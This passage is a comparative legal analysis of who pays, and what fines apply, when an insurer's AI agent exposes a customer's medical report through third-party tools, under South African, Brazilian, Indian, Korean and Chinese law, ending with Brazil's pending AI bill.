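Liability under the Act does not require fault, but she must still show a breach. The security duty requires only reasonable measures, so whether the insurer was careless still matters. She has two easier arguments. Sections 8 and 21 make the insurer answerable for an operator's poor security, so she can rely on the translation company's failings if it counts as an operator. She could also argue under section 10 that sending her name was excessive. Without it, the stolen medical report would have been much harder to connect to her.

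The insurer has five possible defences: an event beyond anyone's control, her consent, her own fault, an exemption from the regulator, or a claim that compliance "was not reasonably practicable in the circumstances". It would probably rely on the last and argue that nobody could vet a company the agent had found seconds earlier. A court should ask why the insurer let the agent use companies that nobody could vet. The defence is weaker still for the misdirected report, because the insurer had a suitable translator under contract.

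She can't sue the translation company under section 99 while it works only for the insurer, because that section allows claims only against a controller. She might have a claim under South Africa's general law of privacy, but she would have to pursue a foreign company she had never heard of.

Article 42 of Brazil's LGPD gives her more parties to sue. A controller or processor that breaks data protection law must repair the harm this causes. A processor is jointly liable with the controller if it broke the law or ignored the controller's lawful instructions, so she can collect the full amount from either. Controllers directly involved in the harmful processing are jointly liable too. The hospital at hop 4 is a controller, but it had no part in the translation, so she couldn't hold it liable for the break-in.

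Article 43 of Brazil's data protection law excuses a company that proves it did not do the processing, did not break the law, or that the harm was exclusively the fault of the data subject or a third party. Companies that blame a hacker as the third party have had little success. In December 2024 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice refused to excuse an electricity company just because a hacker had caused the leak. Whether a customer has to prove harm depends on the type of data. In 2023 the court required proof from a person whose ordinary data had leaked, but in 2025 one of its panels presumed harm where a life insurer had leaked a customer's sensitive data. The travel insurer's customer is in nearly the same position as the life insurer's. Article 45 also leaves consumer law in place, which generally makes suppliers in the same chain jointly liable without fault.

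India offers her much less. Until May 2027, section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 lets her claim compensation from a company whose negligent security over sensitive data caused her a wrongful loss. The DPDP Act then repeals that section without replacing the right to compensation, and the government keeps any fines. The Board can also fine her up to 10,000 rupees (about $110) for a false or frivolous complaint.

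She may still have a claim under other laws, which section 38 of the Act preserves. She could argue before a consumer commission that exposing her medical report was a deficiency in the insurance service. Section 39 keeps civil courts out of matters that the Board has power to decide, but the Board has no power to award compensation. An insurer would probably contest this argument, and nobody can test it until the new rules take effect.

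South Korea deals with outsourcing more directly. Article 26 of its Personal Information Protection Act treats a processor as the controller's employee when the processor's violation causes harm, so a Korean insurer couldn't defend against her claim by blaming the translation company. It would have to prove that there was no intent or negligence. In serious cases, a court can multiply the damages by up to five.

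China's Article 69 also makes a controller pay damages unless it can show that it was not at fault. Article 20 makes joint controllers jointly liable for harm. It wouldn't apply to a company that only translates, but it would apply if the insurer and the model provider trained a model together on past claims and the model then revealed her diagnosis.

### What regulators can fine

| Country | Maximum fine | Largest known fine |
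|---|---|---|
| South Africa | R10 million (about $600,000) in the 2013 Act, which lets the minister raise it with inflation | R5 million, Department of Justice, 2023 |
| Brazil | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation | R$14,400 (about $3,000), Telekall, 2023 |
| India, from May 2027 | 250 crore rupees (about $27 million) for poor security, 200 crore for failing to report a breach | None |
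| South Korea | 3% of turnover | 624.7 billion won ($409 million), Coupang, 2026 |
| China | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 8.03 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), Didi, 2022 |

The South African and Brazilian records cover only the period up to the end of 2025. The Chinese fine on the ride-hailing company Didi also covered violations of two other laws.

A South African controller seldom pays a fine for the security failure itself. Under section 109 of POPIA, the regulator can fine only for an alleged offence, and poor security is not an offence. The regulator first serves an enforcement notice, and the controller commits an offence if it doesn't comply, so a controller that does what the notice requires can avoid a fine. After an attack on the Department of Justice in 2021, the regulator found that the department had let licences for its security software lapse and ordered it to fix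 this. The department failed to show that it had, and the regulator fined it in July 2023.

Two other offences could bring a fine sooner. Sending health data abroad without the required prior authorisation is an offence, so the insurer might be fined for sending the report to the translation company rather than for the theft. Section 105 makes it an offence to mishandle account numbers seriously or persistently where the controller should have known that this would probably cause substantial damage or distress. The claim file contains the customer's bank details and goes to the model provider in every round, so a leak at hop 2 could lead to prosecution in a way that a leaked medical report would not. A controller can choose a trial instead of an administrative fine, but on conviction the most serious offences carry up to ten years in prison.

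When the regulator sets a fine, it must consider whether the controller "or a third party" could have prevented the contravention, and whether the controller carried out a risk assessment. The first factor helps the insurer after the break-in, but the second counts against it if nobody had assessed what the agent might do.

Brazil's ANPD can fine processors as well as controllers, so a hosting platform there could receive its own penalty. The amounts have been small, partly because most of its early sanctions were against public bodies, which it can't legally fine. Telekall, which it did fine, was a small company that offered lists of voters' WhatsApp contacts for sale. India's Board can fine only for a "significant" breach, after considering its gravity, the type of data and whether the controller acted to reduce the harm. A single report sent to the wrong person might not qualify, but failing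 to tell the Board about it would be a separate breach with its own maximum fine.

South Korea has imposed fines on a different scale. In June 2026 its regulator, PIPC, imposed what Eom and Kang (2026) describe as a record penalty on Coupang, the country's largest online retailer. Reuters' *South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty* (2026) reports that the company had leaked the data of more than 33 million customers. Hwang reports that 423.6 billion won of the penalty was for breaching security duties, which comes to about 12,800 won, or $8, per customer. The other 201.1 billion won was for collecting information without legal grounds about people's activity on other companies' sites. Coupang's logistics unit received a separate penalty of 248 million won.

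Hwang puts Coupang's fine at 2% of sales, while Reuters calculates 1.4% of 2025 revenue. The regulator normally uses average sales over the previous three years, which would explain the difference for a company that has grown quickly. Reuters also reports that the law required Coupang to detect the breach within 72 hours and that it failed to do so, but the Korean rules set 72 hours for reporting a breach after the company learns of it.

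Fines based on turnover don't track harm very closely. The Korea Times (2026) describes a debate about proportionality, because Coupang's fine was more than four times the mobile carrier SK Telecom's fine for its own breach, while Duo, a matchmaking company, received a far lighter sanction for leaking highly sensitive information. Likewise, a translation company with a dozen employees would pay almost nothing for losing a thousand medical reports. Large companies may not pay the announced sums either. In January, Lee (2026) reported in *Korea privacy chief vows to fight SK Telecom suit* that SK Telecom had sued to overturn its fine.

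Coupang's breach grew into a diplomatic dispute with the United States, where its parent is listed, even though its Korean subsidiary has warehouses and bank accounts in South Korea. Regulators in Brazil or South Africa would find it much harder to enforce the law against a translation company with no office in their country. They will usually pursue the insurer instead, because they can find it.

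### Who bears the loss

| | South Africa | Brazil | India, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's harm after the break-in | The insurer, if it or its operator fell short | The insurer or the translation company, whichever she sues, if each broke the law | The customer, unless another law helps her |
| Customer's harm after the misdirected report | The insurer | The insurer, and perhaps the platform | The customer, unless another law helps her |
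| Fine | The insurer, usually only if it ignores a notice | Each company for its own violation | The insurer, if the breach is significant |
| How the insurer can recover what it pays her | By contract, or under general law | From the others responsible, under Article 42 | By contract, or under general law |

In South Africa and Brazil, the insurer will usually pay first and then try to recover the money. After the break-in, it is unlikely to recover much, because the translation company's standard terms probably exclude liability or limit it to the fees paid. Suppose the company charges $2 a report, has translated five reports for the insurer, and limits its liability to the fees of the past twelve months. The insurer could recover at most $10. A court might refuse to enforce so low a limit, but the insurer would have to pay lawyers in another country to find out, and a small company could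 close rather than pay.

Brazil's law lets the insurer recover from others responsible for the harm, in proportion to their part in it, even without a contract. This is useful against a Brazilian platform, but to recover from a company in Singapore, the insurer would need a Brazilian judgment and then a Singaporean court willing to enforce it. ANPD's standard transfer clauses would make this easier because the importer accepts Brazilian jurisdiction, but a company the agent has just found won't have signed them.

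A leak at the model provider at hop 2 would expose every claim file, not just one report, and the provider could afford to pay. But large providers also limit their liability, often to a year's fees. A big customer can sometimes negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, but a mid-sized insurer has little power to do so. Recovering a fine is harder than recovering compensation, because a court may find it against public policy for one company to pay another's penalty. This is uncertain enough that an insurer shouldn't count on an indemnity clause that covers fines.

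After the misdirected report, the insurer has hardly anyone to recover its losses from. The converter's owner only received a file, and the model provider's terms typically warn that outputs can be wrong. The platform might share the blame if its registry listed the two tools in a confusing way or if it had promised that the agent would call only approved tools. Otherwise, the insurer bears the whole loss.

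Recovery by contract is therefore realistic mainly against companies that the insurer chose in advance and that have assets within reach of its courts. The insurer could pay the platform more to accept liability for every tool in its registry. The platform could then demand guarantees from tool providers, and it is in a better position to do so than one insurer with a few Turkish reports a year. Cyber insurance may cover some of the remaining loss, but a policy written for hacking may not cover an agent's mistake. Removing the patient's name before the call costs less than any of these measures and reduces the harm in both cases.

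### Brazil's AI bill

A general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, could change Brazil's liability rules, but it has not passed. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023)). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote until the two houses agreed on a text (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026)). The deputy in charge of it, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. By October the Chamber was discussing the bill together with 37 other proposals (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)).

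Brazil's AI bill was still stuck in the Chamber of Deputies on 23 November. *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) attributes the delay to a group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms. The bill is also contested because it would require AI developers to pay copyright holders, as *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) notes. The bill won't lapse when new deputies take their seats in February 2027, because the Chamber keeps bills that came from the Senate.

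The version the Senate passed creates no separate liability system for AI. Mulholland (2026) quotes the three relevant articles in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*. Article 35 leaves harm to consumers under the Consumer Protection Code. Article 36 leaves other harm under the Civil Code and special legislation, and courts must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk when they decide which kind of liability applies. Article 37 requires a judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

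The customer with the broken hip is a consumer, so Article 35 would change little for her. Article 37 would help her slightly. The LGPD already lets a judge reverse the burden of proof, but the bill would require this if she met its conditions. She probably would, since she has no way to find out which tool call exposed her report.

Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio in Rio de Janeiro, regards this as a step backwards. A committee of jurists had drafted an earlier version with two kinds of liability, depending on how risky the AI system was. Mulholland argues that the current text repeats existing law and lacks rules for dividing responsibility when several companies contribute to the harm, which is the problem at hop 3. The article proposes judging causation by the statistical likelihood that a system set up in a given way would cause that kind of harm, how foreseeable the risk was,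 and how much the developer, supplier and operator each contributed.

Other Brazilian scholars think the existing rules are enough. Mulholland quotes Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argue that new technological questions don't necessarily require new rules, because courts can usually interpret existing ones in the light of the legal system's values. The travel claim partly supports both sides. A Brazilian court could already order the insurer to compensate the customer under the LGPD and consumer law, so she doesn't need the proposed test. But the insurer, the platform and the translation company would need a similar test when they argue over their shares, since Article 42 divides the loss by participation without explaining how to measure participation. Ribeiro's report could still change the three articles, and the bill goes back to the Senate if the Chamber amends it.
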